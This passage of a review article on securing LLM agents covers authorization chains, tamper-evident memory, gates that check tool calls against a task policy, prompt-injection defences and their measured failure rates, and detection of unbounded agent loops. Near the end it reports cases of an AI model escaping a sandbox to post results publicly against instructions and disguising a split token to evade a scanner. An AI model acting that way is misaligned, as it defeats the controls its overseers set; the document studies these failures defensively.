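Current software also falls short of the theory. Gallo examined version 0.2.3 of PIC-X, an open-source implementation of the model, and found that it enforces shrinking permissions but doesn't observe handovers, tie a chain to a particular request or check for revoked permissions. Any approved program that obtains the token and meets its conditions can continue the chain, whether or not a handover was intended. This is close to the kind of credential check that the theory was meant to improve on. Gallo describes planned features that would record actual handovers, but the version examined didn't include them.

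### Memory that can't change the policy

An agent's notes, summaries and saved results influence what it does later, so a system has to protect them from tampering and keep them from changing the agent's permissions.

Rajagopalan and Rao address tampering with what they call authenticated context. Every memory has a named owner, and nobody else can update it. After each step, the software computes a new fingerprint from the previous one, the signature on the request and the result:

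H_{n+1} = SHA256(H_n ‖ σ ‖ result).

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining items together. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so inserting "User has admin role" into the history would change every later fingerprint and reveal the alteration. The memory also has a counter that goes up with each step, so an attacker can't resend an old request. It can hold signed proof that a particular step took place, such as someone granting approval, and a tool can refuse to run without that proof.

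None of this helps when the false or misleading text arrives by the normal route. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the model's own summary turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete emails, and a hash chain would have preserved that summary unchanged.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) addresses this by separating memory from policy in personal archives that mix diary entries, quoted messages and model-written comments. The policy is a numbered document with the owner's signature and a fingerprint of the previous version. Only a new version signed by the owner can replace it. A diary entry that reads "I should agree" does not change the policy, even if the owner wrote it, and neither does a model's summary of that entry. The same rule would suit an agent's memory equally well.

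Each item in the archive also has a type, such as observation, quotation or generated text, and links to the items it came from. If a model copies a claim through five summaries, the system can trace all five to one source and avoid counting them as separate pieces of evidence. This depends on correct labels and complete links, which signatures can't guarantee.

Alpay and Alpay also ran a small test of whether labels alone are enough. They wrote 32 invented cases about, for example, whether someone had given permission to share information. They then added one or five copies of a model-style summary that contradicted the original record. The model answered each yes-or-no question twice, with the options in a different order, which made 64 answers. It saw the records without source labels, with labels, or after a filter had removed the summaries:

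| Copies of the false summary | Correct without labels | Correct with labels | Correct with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 of 64 | 45 of 64 | 45 of 64 |
| 1 | 36 of 64 | 34 of 64 | 45 of 64 |
| 5 | 28 of 64 | 32 of 64 | 45 of 64 |

Labels helped when there was no false summary. With five copies of the false summary, the model did no better than guessing, even though its instructions told it to prioritize the owner's original statements. The filter's results stayed the same by design, because the model received an identical prompt each time. The model still got 19 answers wrong with the filter, so keeping bad text out doesn't ensure that a model understands the rest.

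The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, is tiny by current standards. It was also unreliable even without a false summary, since swapping the order of the options changed its answer in 19 of the 32 cases with labelled records. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent would be misled, and Alpay and Alpay did not test the signed policy itself.

An agent couldn't use such a blunt filter anyway, because it needs its own notes to continue a long task. A more practical arrangement lets those notes influence the agent's work but not its permissions. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, an agent with a faulty summary could still have tried to delete emails, but an enforcement point with a read-only policy would have blocked the deletions. Someone or something would first have had to turn "don't act until I tell you to" into a policy that code can enforce.

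## How is each action checked against the declared task?

The natural time to check an action against the policy is after the model requests a tool call and before the harness runs it. The model can do this itself if its prompt tells it to, or code outside the model can do it. Both methods have the most trouble with actions that the task needs but the user never mentioned.

### Asking the model to check itself

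The simplest method is to put the rules in the prompt and instruct the model to consult them before each action. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) tried this on four agents that manage a supermarket supply chain. Before each call to the model, the harness adds the rules that apply to that agent and the reason for each one. For example, one rule requires human approval for orders above $10,000 because of the financial risk. The model must name its intended action, check it against the rules, and then proceed, correct the action or pass the decision to a person.

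The researchers ran each of four scenarios ten times with varied wording, and the agents decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs. The paper also reports 100% precision for escalation, since all 19 decisions that the agents passed to a person needed human review. The agents failed to escalate a 20th decision that also needed review, on a $45,000 purchase order, where the agent found the right rules but reached the wrong conclusion.

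Forty runs are too few to establish an error rate. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.6% to 17%. Even the observed 5% would be high for an agent that works for hours, because it would mean a 92% chance of at least one wrong decision in 50.

Bandara and colleagues argue that rules a model reasons about produce more robust behavior than rules enforced from outside, much as employees who understand a policy can apply it to new situations. Their experiment doesn't test this claim because it doesn't compare the two approaches. They also report no compliance rate for the same agents without the rules. They recommend adding a deterministic layer where an application needs guaranteed compliance, and this recommendation seems a better lesson to draw from the $45,000 order.

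In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three models with and without a general instruction to check authorization. They restored simulated banking conversations to a point where an agent was about to act and had the models continue from there. In some runs, they also instructed the model, in the system prompt, to identify what the user had authorized, "take the smallest lawful next step" and not infer any further authorization.

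The models behaved much the same with and without the instruction. In a case involving a stolen card, Gemini 3.1 Pro permanently blocked the card without the required verification in all three runs with the instruction and all three without it. GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 avoided this error. But the comparison covered only 72 runs from four starting points, and Guo and colleagues don't give a separate violation rate for each condition, so the instruction may have had a modest benefit that they couldn't detect.

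This seems to conflict with the experiments by Qu and colleagues and by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, in which a stated limit prevented most oversteps. The results probably differ because those prompts supplied a limit the model would otherwise have had to guess, while Guo and colleagues' instruction only told the model to look again at what it already had. Prompts may therefore be a good way to tell a model the rules but a poor way to enforce them.

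In another case, Gemini correctly raised the cash-withdrawal limit on an eligible account and then raised it on an ineligible one. Checking only the first action would have missed the error, so a reliable check has to cover every call.

### From a tool request to a decision

The harness carries out every tool call, so code outside the model can refuse one. Surapani and colleagues apply to these calls the old computer security principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access when it happens instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start of a run.

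Das (2026), in *tool_use Is Not invoke()*, sets out how such a gate could work. Suppose that the agent in the sales example requests an email to one of the lost customers. In the first version of the proposal, revision 00, the harness handles the request roughly as follows:

1. It waits for the complete request, then reads the tool's name and the arguments (the recipient, subject and text).
2. It puts the arguments into a standard form and computes their hash.
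3. It creates a record containing the hash, the tool, the agent, the person the agent works for, the purpose, an expiry time and the type of consequence, which here is communication.
4. It holds the request while it checks the record against the policy.
5. If the policy allows the email, it stores evidence of the decision and issues a permission that works once, for that hash only.
6. Just before sending, it hashes the arguments again, compares the result with the permission, confirms the destination and uses up the permission.
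7. It sends the email. If any check has failed or timed out, it returns an error to the model instead, and the model can try something else.

The second hash stops an agent from getting approval for one recipient and then writing to another. The single-use permission stops a retry from making the same payment twice. When a model requests several calls at once, the gate approves or rejects each one separately, so permission to search doesn't cover a payment in the same message. When an agent fills in a web form, the hash has to cover the values in the form, because the model's description of them may be wrong.

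All of this ensures that the call that runs is the one the gate allowed. Whether the gate should have allowed it depends on the policy check in step 4.

Das's proposal is an Internet-Draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. This carries less weight than it might appear to, because Das, an independent inventor, is the only author, and the IETF's copy of revision 02, dated 28 August 2026, lists no publication stream and describes Internet-Drafts as "work in progress". According to IETF's *I-D Action* (2026), revision 03 followed on 5 September. It requires the gate to refuse financial, physical and certain other serious actions unless the gate can verify a current permission, and adds a signed receipt for every decision.

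Others have proposed similar gates. Chen and Su (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization*, separate the component that decides from the one that intercepts the action, but their February draft expired on 18 August. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, presents an open specification from APort Technologies for a gate that also checks calls against a written policy before they run. The basic design of the gate is fairly uncontroversial, but designers disagree more about how it should decide.

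### Write the policy before reading the data

One approach is to derive a policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything that could mislead it. Conseca, a 2025 design, uses a language model to write this policy for each task. The model receives the request and some trusted background, such as the available tools, but no emails or web pages that an outsider could have written. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, with what arguments, and why. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

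For the sales summary, the policy might be:

| Tool | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Query the sales database | Allow | Read-only, last quarter's orders |
| Write a file | Allow | One page in the reports folder |
| Send email | Refuse | None |

Even with this policy in place, a hidden instruction in a customer's record could lead the agent to request an email. The code would refuse the request because it checks the call against the table and doesn't read the record. The same protection applies when there is no attacker and the agent's own earlier outputs have led it to attempt a discount campaign.

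Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules. A rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, and can specify what happens after a refusal, such as showing an error message or asking the user a question. People can write the rules, or a model can generate them from the request and update them during the run.

Updating the policy helps when a need becomes clear only after the agent has seen some data. It also weakens the protection, because the model that updates the policy may already have read misleading text. If the sales agent's plan to send discounts led to a policy update that allowed email, the gate would then allow the agent to drift from its task. The designer can reduce this risk by letting updates only narrow permissions, but then the policy still can't allow an action nobody foresaw.

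AgentSpec (2026), a related system, also uses code to enforce rules written in a special language. According to Bandara and colleagues, it prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. This is good evidence that code can enforce existing rules quickly, but it doesn't show whether a model can derive the right rules from a one-sentence request, which is the harder part of Conseca's approach.

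### Fix the plan in code

CaMeL, published by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues in 2025, restricts the order of actions as well as the tools. A planner model sees the user's request but not the contents of tool results, and it writes the task as a short program. A separate reader model extracts information from untrusted text but can't call any tools. If the user asks the agent to send Alice £200, the program might look like this:

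```
account = find_contact("Alice").account_number
send_money(to=account, amount=200)
```

An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before the payment, code checks those labels against a policy. The policy could allow an account number from the user's contacts but not one from an incoming email. Text in an email can't add another payment to the program, because the planner never reads the email.

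This gives a much stronger guarantee than telling a model to ignore suspicious instructions, but it works only if the planner can write the program without seeing the data. A request to "deal with whatever this email asks for" gives the planner almost no information about what the program should do. The program can include conditions, such as paying an invoice only if it is below £500, but only for situations the planner anticipated.

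The labels also can't show that a value is correct. If the contact list has the wrong account number for Alice, the program will send the money to the wrong account because the contact list is an approved source.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent-Sentry, a 2026 system that limits agents according to where their information came from. The Agent-Sentry researchers observed that when a task delegates a lot, every argument of a legitimate action can come from untrusted retrieved material. Judged only by labels of origin, that action resembles an attack.

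### Ask whether the action serves the goal

Task Shield (2024) instead uses a model to judge whether each proposed tool call, and each instruction that appears in a tool result, contributes to the user's stated goals. If one doesn't, the harness sends the agent feedback that directs it back to its task.

Unlike a fixed policy, a judge can approve a useful action that no one listed in advance. But the judge is another language model reading text that may persuade it, so it shares some weaknesses with the judges in refinement loops. Contributing to a goal is also a looser standard than being authorized. Looking through customer accounts might well help explain a fall in sales, but the sales manager hadn't agreed to it.

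Several 2026 systems try to make the judgement more precise by finding out what caused the agent to propose an action:

- CausalArmor compares how much support for the action comes from the user's request and how much from untrusted text.
- AgentWatcher identifies the text that influenced the action and has a model apply explicit rules to it.
- AttriGuard tests whether the agent would still propose the same call if outside text had less control over it.

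The reasoning behind these checks is appealing, because something has probably gone wrong if a sentence on a web page caused the agent to send money and the user's request didn't. But an agent uses tools so that their results will affect what it does next.

Researchers often test defences of this kind on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking and email while some tool results contain planted instructions. A defence can do well there by blocking anything that outside text influenced, if the user's request contains all the details the agent needs. The ARGUS paper, which Ahad and colleagues cite, notes that benchmarks often assume such fully specified requests. High task success under that assumption is weak evidence of how a defence performs in ordinary delegation, where the agent has to find details itself.

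### Influence is not authority

Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent looks it up and makes the transfer. The lookup strongly influenced the action, since the transfer couldn't have happened without it, but the user chose the recipient. If an instruction planted in a tool result made the agent pay Mallory instead, the tool result would also have influenced the action, but without the user's permission.

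Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases to separate these two things. In each case, they kept the user's permission, the action and its effect the same, but moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. They also tested a matching unauthorized action, such as paying Mallory.

They then calculated a score of the type CausalArmor uses. It measures how much the user's request supports an action by removing the request and seeing how much less the model favours the action, and it does the same for the untrusted text. In simplified form,

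score = support from the user − support from the tool result.

A lower score is a stronger sign of an attack. With Llama, moving the value to the tool reduced the user's support by 0.43 on average and raised the tool's by 0.75, so the score fell by 1.18. The score fell in all 24 cases with both Llama and Gemma.

| Measure (95% confidence interval) | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score when the value moves to a tool | −1.18 (−1.28 to −1.08) | −1.01 (−1.15 to −0.88) |
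| Unauthorized action's score minus the authorized action's | −0.53 (−0.77 to −0.30) | −0.46 (−0.68 to −0.25) |
| How much farther the harmless move shifted the score than the loss of authorization did | 0.65 (0.45 to 0.86) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.82) |

The score contains useful information, because unauthorized actions looked more like attacks on average. But a harmless account number lookup changed the score more than paying the wrong person did. The lookup had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases for Llama but only 14 for Gemma, so the Gemma result holds mainly on average.

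Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At a threshold that flagged none of the 48 authorized actions, Llama's score caught 12 of the 48 unauthorized ones and Gemma's caught 18. At a threshold of zero, they caught 36 and 44, but also flagged 30 and 35 of the authorized actions.

The cases are artificial, and Ahad and colleagues supplied the unauthorized actions instead of waiting for a model to choose them. They also reconstructed CausalArmor's score from its description because the code wasn't available. For these reasons, the results can't be read as error rates for CausalArmor in use. But they found the same pattern in 29 actions from ordinary benchmark tasks. The user's request had more influence than the tools in 75.0% of cases where the user supplied the necessary value, compared with 16.7% where the agent had to look it up. The difference was 58.3 percentage points, with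 a wide interval of 15.6 to 93.9.

### What happens when detectors act on influence

Ahad and colleagues also examined complete guardrails, which do more than apply a threshold. When outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and only 4 of 24 authorized ones. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, it flagged all 48 actions, so it would have blocked the legitimate action of an agent that correctly ignored a planted instruction.

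In a separate test on 200 inputs, turning on AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 60% to 28%. Part of this drop may occur because the software responds to a flag by cancelling the call and deleting earlier tool results, which contain information the agent needs to continue.

AttriGuard has a different weakness. It makes a reference run in which outside text has less control, and if the agent's call exactly matches one from that run, the call passes automatically. Other calls go to a more flexible review. Ahad and colleagues put each of their 24 cases through it ten times:

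| Outcome | Authorized calls | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 70 of 240 (29.2%) | 138 of 240 (57.5%) |
| Blocked, among those reviewed | 112 of 169 (66.3%) | 86 of 101 (85.1%) |
| Blocked overall | 113 of 240 (47.1%) | 87 of 240 (36.3%) |

The review is stricter with unauthorized calls, but more than half of those calls never reach it. Overall, AttriGuard blocked unauthorized calls 10.8 percentage points less often than authorized ones. The interval runs from 36.3 points less often to 14.6 points more often, so the experiment can't establish which kind AttriGuard blocks more often.

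AttriGuard did considerably better when Ahad and colleagues let agents continue after a decision. They ran 14 benchmark tasks for a total of 420 runs. When outside text conflicted with the user, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it, a reduction of 21.4 percentage points (interval 4.3 to 42.9). The researchers had predicted that AttriGuard would reduce authorized outcomes under conflict, but these occurred in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

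A refusal doesn't end the run. After AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized actions, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 cases. After it blocked 9 authorized actions, the agent never achieved the authorized outcome. Blocking an action can therefore correct a run or make it fail, and a test that ends when the action is allowed or blocked misses both effects.

Refusals can weaken later checks. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, a refusal that returned only empty results could cause the next set of tool calls to skip the normal check. This affected 18 of 168 sensitive calls, two of which produced the unauthorized outcome. A small patch fixed the bug, and the researchers don't claim that other systems have it. Still, it is a good reason to test a gate over a whole run.

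Task success also doesn't reliably show what the agent did. In 13 of the 420 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's test without preserving the effect the user had authorized. Ahad and colleagues also had three models repeat single decisions from earlier runs, giving 78 pairs of model and decision. In 23 pairs, the action usually changed even though the task still passed. In 22 of those pairs, the model used the intended tool, so a log of tool names alone would not have shown the change. A gate therefore has to examine arguments such as the recipient and the amount.

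### An action nobody mentioned

The designs differ most clearly in how they handle actions that the task needs but the user didn't name. Suppose the sales agent finds that the northern branch records its sales in Norwegian kroner, while the others use pounds. To calculate a total, it has to query the finance department's exchange-rate table. The manager didn't mention this table but would almost certainly want the agent to use it. A good check would allow the query and still refuse the twelve discount emails.

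These are the outcomes one would expect from how each design works, not test results:

| Design | Exchange-rate query | Discount emails |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Probably allowed | Depends on the model's reasoning at the time |
| Policy written beforehand (Conseca) | Refused, unless the policy happened to include the table | Refused |
| Policy with updates (Progent) | Allowed if an update adds the table | Refused, unless an update adds email |
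| Plan fixed in code (CaMeL) | Not in the program, unless the planner expected several currencies | Not in the program |
| Judge of the user's goal (Task Shield) | Probably allowed | Probably refused, though a persuasive explanation might get them through |
| Influence detector | At risk of refusal, because a tool result created the need | At risk of refusal for the same reason |

The influence detector handles this example worst, because a figure in the database prompted both actions and the detector cannot independently determine which one the manager would want. A fixed policy or plan reliably stops the emails but can also stop the useful query. A judge is more likely to allow the query but is less reliable at stopping the emails.

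The sensible choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the gate wrongly refuses the query, the manager gets a late or incomplete summary, but if it wrongly allows the emails, nobody can unsend them. It makes sense to require explicit authority for anything that sends, pays, deletes or changes something, and let a judge decide on unforeseen requests to read data. Das's records would support this split because they label each call with its type of consequence. But some reading also needs a fixed rule. The sales agent only read the customer accounts, and a judge could easily have accepted that as research into the fall in northern sales.

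## How are unbounded loops found and stopped?

A gate that checks each tool call separately can approve every call in an endless loop. If the sales agent queried the sales database ten thousand times, each query would be read-only and within scope, but the manager would get a large bill and still not have a summary. Developers can check an agent's code for such loops before it runs, and limit and monitor the agent while it runs.

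### A loop that only the model can end

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a repeated path through an agent's program that keeps triggering costly actions or adding to stored data without an effective stopping bound. The word "infinite" is slightly misleading, because the failure is the lack of any guarantee that the loop will end, and such a loop may still end normally almost every time.

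Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project, and concerns a function that calls models from the Chinese company Moonshot. In simplified form:

```
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    result = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = result.finish_reason
    for call in result.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages.append(result.message)
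            messages.append(tool_message(call.arguments))
        else:
            break
return result
```

The finish reason is a label returned with the model's output, and "tool_calls" means that the model has requested a tool. After a request for a web search, the function adds two messages to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces output without a tool request. This usually happens, but the model's output depends on the search results, and the code sets no limit on rounds, tool calls or time. An effective bound has to end the loop regardless of what the model outputs.

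The `break` leaves only the inner loop over the tool calls, so the outer loop continues. If the model's first request is for some other tool, the function adds nothing to the conversation and sends the model the same prompt again, which may well produce the same request.

The cost of such a loop grows faster than the number of calls, because each call includes the whole conversation so far. Suppose the first prompt is 2,000 tokens long and each round adds 1,000. Over n calls the model processes

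2,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. That is 65,000 tokens for 10 calls and 5.15 million for 100, so ten times the calls means about 79 times the tokens. (Caching the repeated text makes it cheaper.) Eventually the conversation would outgrow the model's context window, and the resulting error might end the loop. An agent that compacts its history doesn't have even that accidental limit.

### Finding these loops in the code

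Hou and colleagues built a tool called IAL-Scan that looks for unbounded loops in source code without running it. It works in five steps:

1. **Extract the operations.** IAL-Scan reads a project's Python files and records loops, model calls, tool calls, additions to stored data, exits and limits in a common format. Agent frameworks hide many of these. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can create a loop by declaring that step A leads to step B and step B leads to step A, without writing a loop statement. The researchers therefore also described to the tool how eight frameworks behave.
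2. **Build a graph.** Each relevant operation becomes a point, with arrows to the operations it can lead to. The arrows include retries after an error and handovers between agents.
3. **Find the cycles.** The tool looks for groups of operations in which each one can lead to all the others, and for operations that lead back to themselves. It discards ordinary loops, such as those that page through search results.
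4. **Check for a bound.** The tool identifies what decides whether each cycle continues, such as a counter, the model's output or an error. It then looks for a limit that covers the whole cycle.
5. **Filter the candidates.** GPT-5.5 reads the code around unclear candidates and can suggest dropping some. It can't add any, and the tool accepts a suggestion only if the code supports it.

In bisheng, the fourth step finds that the loop depends on the finish reason. The finish reason comes from the model, so the tool records the exit but doesn't count it as a bound.

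The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 open-source agent projects. It found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects, and the filter reduced these to 74 findings. Two of the researchers read the code for each finding and confirmed 68 of them (91.9%), in 47 projects. The six false alarms had an effective bound that the tool missed, such as a framework's default limit of three iterations. A confirmed finding means the code lacks an effective bound, not that anyone has seen the loop run indefinitely.

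| What repeats without an effective bound | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 | 13 |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Retries are the most common unbounded loops, probably because they look harmless to developers. The project LiteRAG ignores parsing errors and keeps asking the model for a plan until it gets one it can parse and accept, so it would ask indefinitely if the model kept getting the format wrong. An assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a template for developers has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. It labels that message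 as coming from the user, so the conversation could fill up with instructions the user never gave.

### How many loops did IAL-Scan miss?

No other tool was built for this job, so Hou and colleagues compared IAL-Scan with two general methods, both also using GPT-5.5:

| Method | Findings | Confirmed failures found, of 68 | Tokens per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-Scan | 74 | 68 | 4,200 |
| Codex, given the whole project | 140 | 50 | 141,900 |
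| GPT-5.5, given one file at a time | 183 | 23 | 18,100 |

The comparison favours IAL-Scan by design. It covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had found a candidate, and it counted only the 68 failures IAL-Scan had reported, so IAL-Scan couldn't miss any of them. The other methods also worked under tight limits. Codex ran out of time or hit an error limit in 75 projects, and the file-by-file method read only 12,958 of the 34,634 Python files, many of them in part.

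The researchers partly corrected for this by checking 239 places that only the other methods had flagged. Seven were real failures, so IAL-Scan had found 68 of the 75 known failures (91%), while Codex had found at most 57 (76%). IAL-Scan is probably still the better method, and it is certainly cheaper. But nobody looked for missed loops in the other 6,285 projects, so 47 is a minimum and a poor guide to how common unbounded loops are.

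Hou and colleagues also removed parts of the tool one at a time. False alarms rose from 6 to 215 without the framework descriptions, and to 272 without the GPT-5.5 filter. Removing any one of the four code-analysis parts also reduced the confirmed failures found to between 60 and 62. That drop could be due to chance, since three runs of the complete tool found 68, 64 and 60. Removing the check for bounds, which implements the paper's central idea, added only 25 candidates and 4 false alarms. The filter also looks for limits, so it may have largely compensated for the missing check.

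The filter's results vary with the model used. With three other models as the filter, the tool found only 41 to 54 of the 68 failures. The earlier steps produced the same 340 candidates every time, including all 68 failures. A developer checking a single project could reasonably skip the filter and read every candidate, since the affected projects had an average of only 1.3 each.

### Ten turns inside, five rounds outside

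A limit can be present and working but still fail to stop a run, because it covers only part of the repeated path. Suppose that an agent may take 10 turns to write a draft, a judge may ask for up to 5 drafts, and the harness may try the whole job 3 times if something fails. With one model call per turn, the agent can make

10 × 5 × 3 = 150 model calls.

The judge adds up to 15 more calls. Because the limits multiply, small values in the settings file can allow many calls. If the setting allows three retries after a first attempt, rather than three attempts in total, the agent's maximum rises from 150 turns to 200. If each of the 150 turns could start another agent with its own 10-turn limit, those agents could make 1,500 further calls.

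If the limit of five drafts is removed, each draft still ends after 10 turns, but the agent starts again with a fresh count whenever the judge rejects one. After n drafts it has made 10n calls, and n has no maximum. The limit of three attempts doesn't help either, because the first attempt may never finish. The judge will probably approve a draft eventually, but this exit again depends on a model's output.

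OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, includes an example program that waits for a person to type a message, runs the agent, prints the answer and starts again, forever. The loop is harmless because the agent runs only when the person types something. A developer could easily make it unbounded by replacing the typed message with another agent's output. Each run would still have a turn limit, but the exchange as a whole would have none.

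The remedy is a single budget for the whole job, such as 60 model calls or five dollars, shared by every level. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks provide such budgets by default and carry them along the whole feedback path, so that developers don't have to remember to set a separate limit at each level.

### What current frameworks limit

The main frameworks offer several kinds of limit, each with a gap:

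| Setting | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, maximum turns | Turns in one run, including those after a handover to another agent | A new run starts a new count |
| OpenAI, tool timeout | The duration of one tool call | The number of calls |
| Anthropic, maximum turns | Turns that use a tool | The count restarts for a message that was waiting when the limit was reached |
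| Anthropic, maximum budget | Spending in dollars, including by subagents (agents that the main agent starts) | Anything harmful that costs little |
| LangGraph, recursion limit | Steps through the workflow | The cost and duration of each step |

Anthropic's software sets no default turn limit or budget, so a run without either continues until the model finishes. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but notes that a request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time, and it recommends setting a budget for agents in production. Restarting the turn count for a waiting message makes sense when a person sent it. If another program sends the messages, the turn limit alone doesn't effectively bound the run.

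LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* explains the error that appears when a LangGraph workflow exceeds its step limit. It advises developers to look for an unintended cycle or, if the workflow is simply complex, to raise the limit, which its example sets to 1,000. Raising the limit is sensible for a long workflow, but an endless loop will just run longer and cost more before it fails.

Stopping at a limit can also waste good work. In the LangChain forum post *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reports that the error seems to discard the agent's partial answer. OpenAI's software lets developers return a prepared message instead of an error, such as one asking the user to narrow the request. This is friendlier, but the surrounding program has to recognize that the message signals a failure, or a judge might reject it as a poor answer and start another run.

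### Detecting a lack of progress

A turn limit has to be high enough for the longest legitimate task, so an agent that gets stuck on its third turn can waste all the remaining turns. Several systems try to detect a stuck agent before it reaches the limit.

One approach is to look for repeated tool calls. The coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) hashes each call's tool name and arguments and compares the result with the hashes of the 20 most recent calls. Its developers added this check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. It catches such a loop within three repetitions, much sooner than the agent's existing limits did.

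An exact hash can easily miss a loop if the calls vary slightly. For example, searches for `sales_q3.csv` and `sales_Q3.csv` produce different hashes. Identical calls can also be legitimate, such as when the agent repeatedly checks the status of a long job. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests hashing the result along with the call, which would distinguish a status that changes from one that doesn't. It also suggests comparing the meaning of successive actions, or defining a measure of progress for the task and intervening when it stops improving.

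The guide's options for a stuck agent include going back to an earlier checkpoint, returning partial results to the user, and adding the message "You seem to be repeating actions. Try a different approach." That message could lead an agent to act out of scope. Trying another approach helps when the obstacle is a missing file, but when it is a permission check, the agent may look for a way around the check, as the to-do-list agent did with a protected task. It would be safer for the harness to return control to the user whenever the obstacle is a refusal.

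Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoop*, compare both the tool calls and the results of neighbouring rounds, and they allow for small differences. For two texts x and y, the similarity is

ρ(x, y) = 0.55 Lex(x, y) + 0.45 Jac(x, y).

Lex measures how closely the wording matches. Jac is the number of distinct words the texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A search for "northern sales" and one for "northern sales fall" share two words out of three, so Jac is about 0.67. The researchers acknowledge a weakness, which is that a paraphrase with different words would count as new.

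A second model also checks whether the draft answer covers everything the user asked for and whether the evidence supports it. If evidence is missing, the agent continues. If the evidence is there but the answer is incomplete, the agent writes up what it has. If the answer is complete and the last two rounds were alike, the run ends.

On ToolBench, a set of tasks that require several tools, agents took about 3.4 rounds with this control and 7.43 without it. Accuracy was 93.8% with it and 61.2% without. On a second set of tasks, agents took 4.23 rounds with the control and 6.86 without it, and accuracy was 94.9% with it and 58.4% without. The version without the control also lacked the step that assembles the final answer, so the extra rounds may not have caused the errors. The tests used small open-weight models.

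AgentLoop doesn't effectively bound a run by itself. It gives missing evidence priority over similarity between rounds, so if the agent keeps getting the same useless result and the checking model keeps flagging missing evidence, the run continues until it reaches a fixed maximum number of rounds. Detecting a lack of progress can prevent most of the wasted calls, but the fixed limit is still necessary.

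### Keeping a record of finished steps

A loop does more damage when each round repeats an action with real-world effects, such as placing an order. A record of finished steps can prevent this if the harness uses it to block repeated actions.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with simulated procurement projects. The user gave the agent a plan with up to 15 steps, asked for them out of order, cancelled some along the way and sometimes mentioned a step that was already finished. The agent had to carry out each step once, unless the user clearly asked for it again. The researchers compared four ways of giving the agent the project's status. These are the results for Qwen3-235B without extra reasoning on each turn:

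| What the agent received | Projects with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist with every message | 55% |
| An instruction for each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus code that refused wrong steps | 98% |

In one project, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The agent with the checklist wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed" and obtained the certificate again.

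For the two strongest methods, the software marked a step as finished only when it had a receipt showing that the step had run, regardless of what the agent claimed. This matters in a loop because a model can wrongly report success and stop too early, or forget a success and repeat the step.

The advantage of refusing steps depends on the model and the task. When Qwen3-235B reasoned on every turn, the last two methods no longer differed significantly. On a separate airline customer service benchmark, the gate raised the same model's success rate from 39% to 54%, but it made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the airline's policy. On a third benchmark, where the agent had to recognize from free text when an action was due, the gate was often wrong, and the smaller model did worse with it than with the conversation alone.

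A gate like this can refuse a repeated order, but it can't make the agent do a step it has skipped. It also doesn't end the loop, since the agent can keep requesting the same order and being refused. The gate limits the damage from each round, but the run still needs a cap on the number of rounds.

### Watching the whole sequence of actions

Repetition is one sign of trouble in a long run, but an agent can also try something different every time and make steady progress toward an outcome the user would not approve.

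OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case involving an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model was told to post the results of a programming benchmark only to Slack, the company's chat system. It instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

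In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them at runtime, so that the scanner never detected the whole token. This would be hard to catch by checking single actions, because each piece looks harmless.

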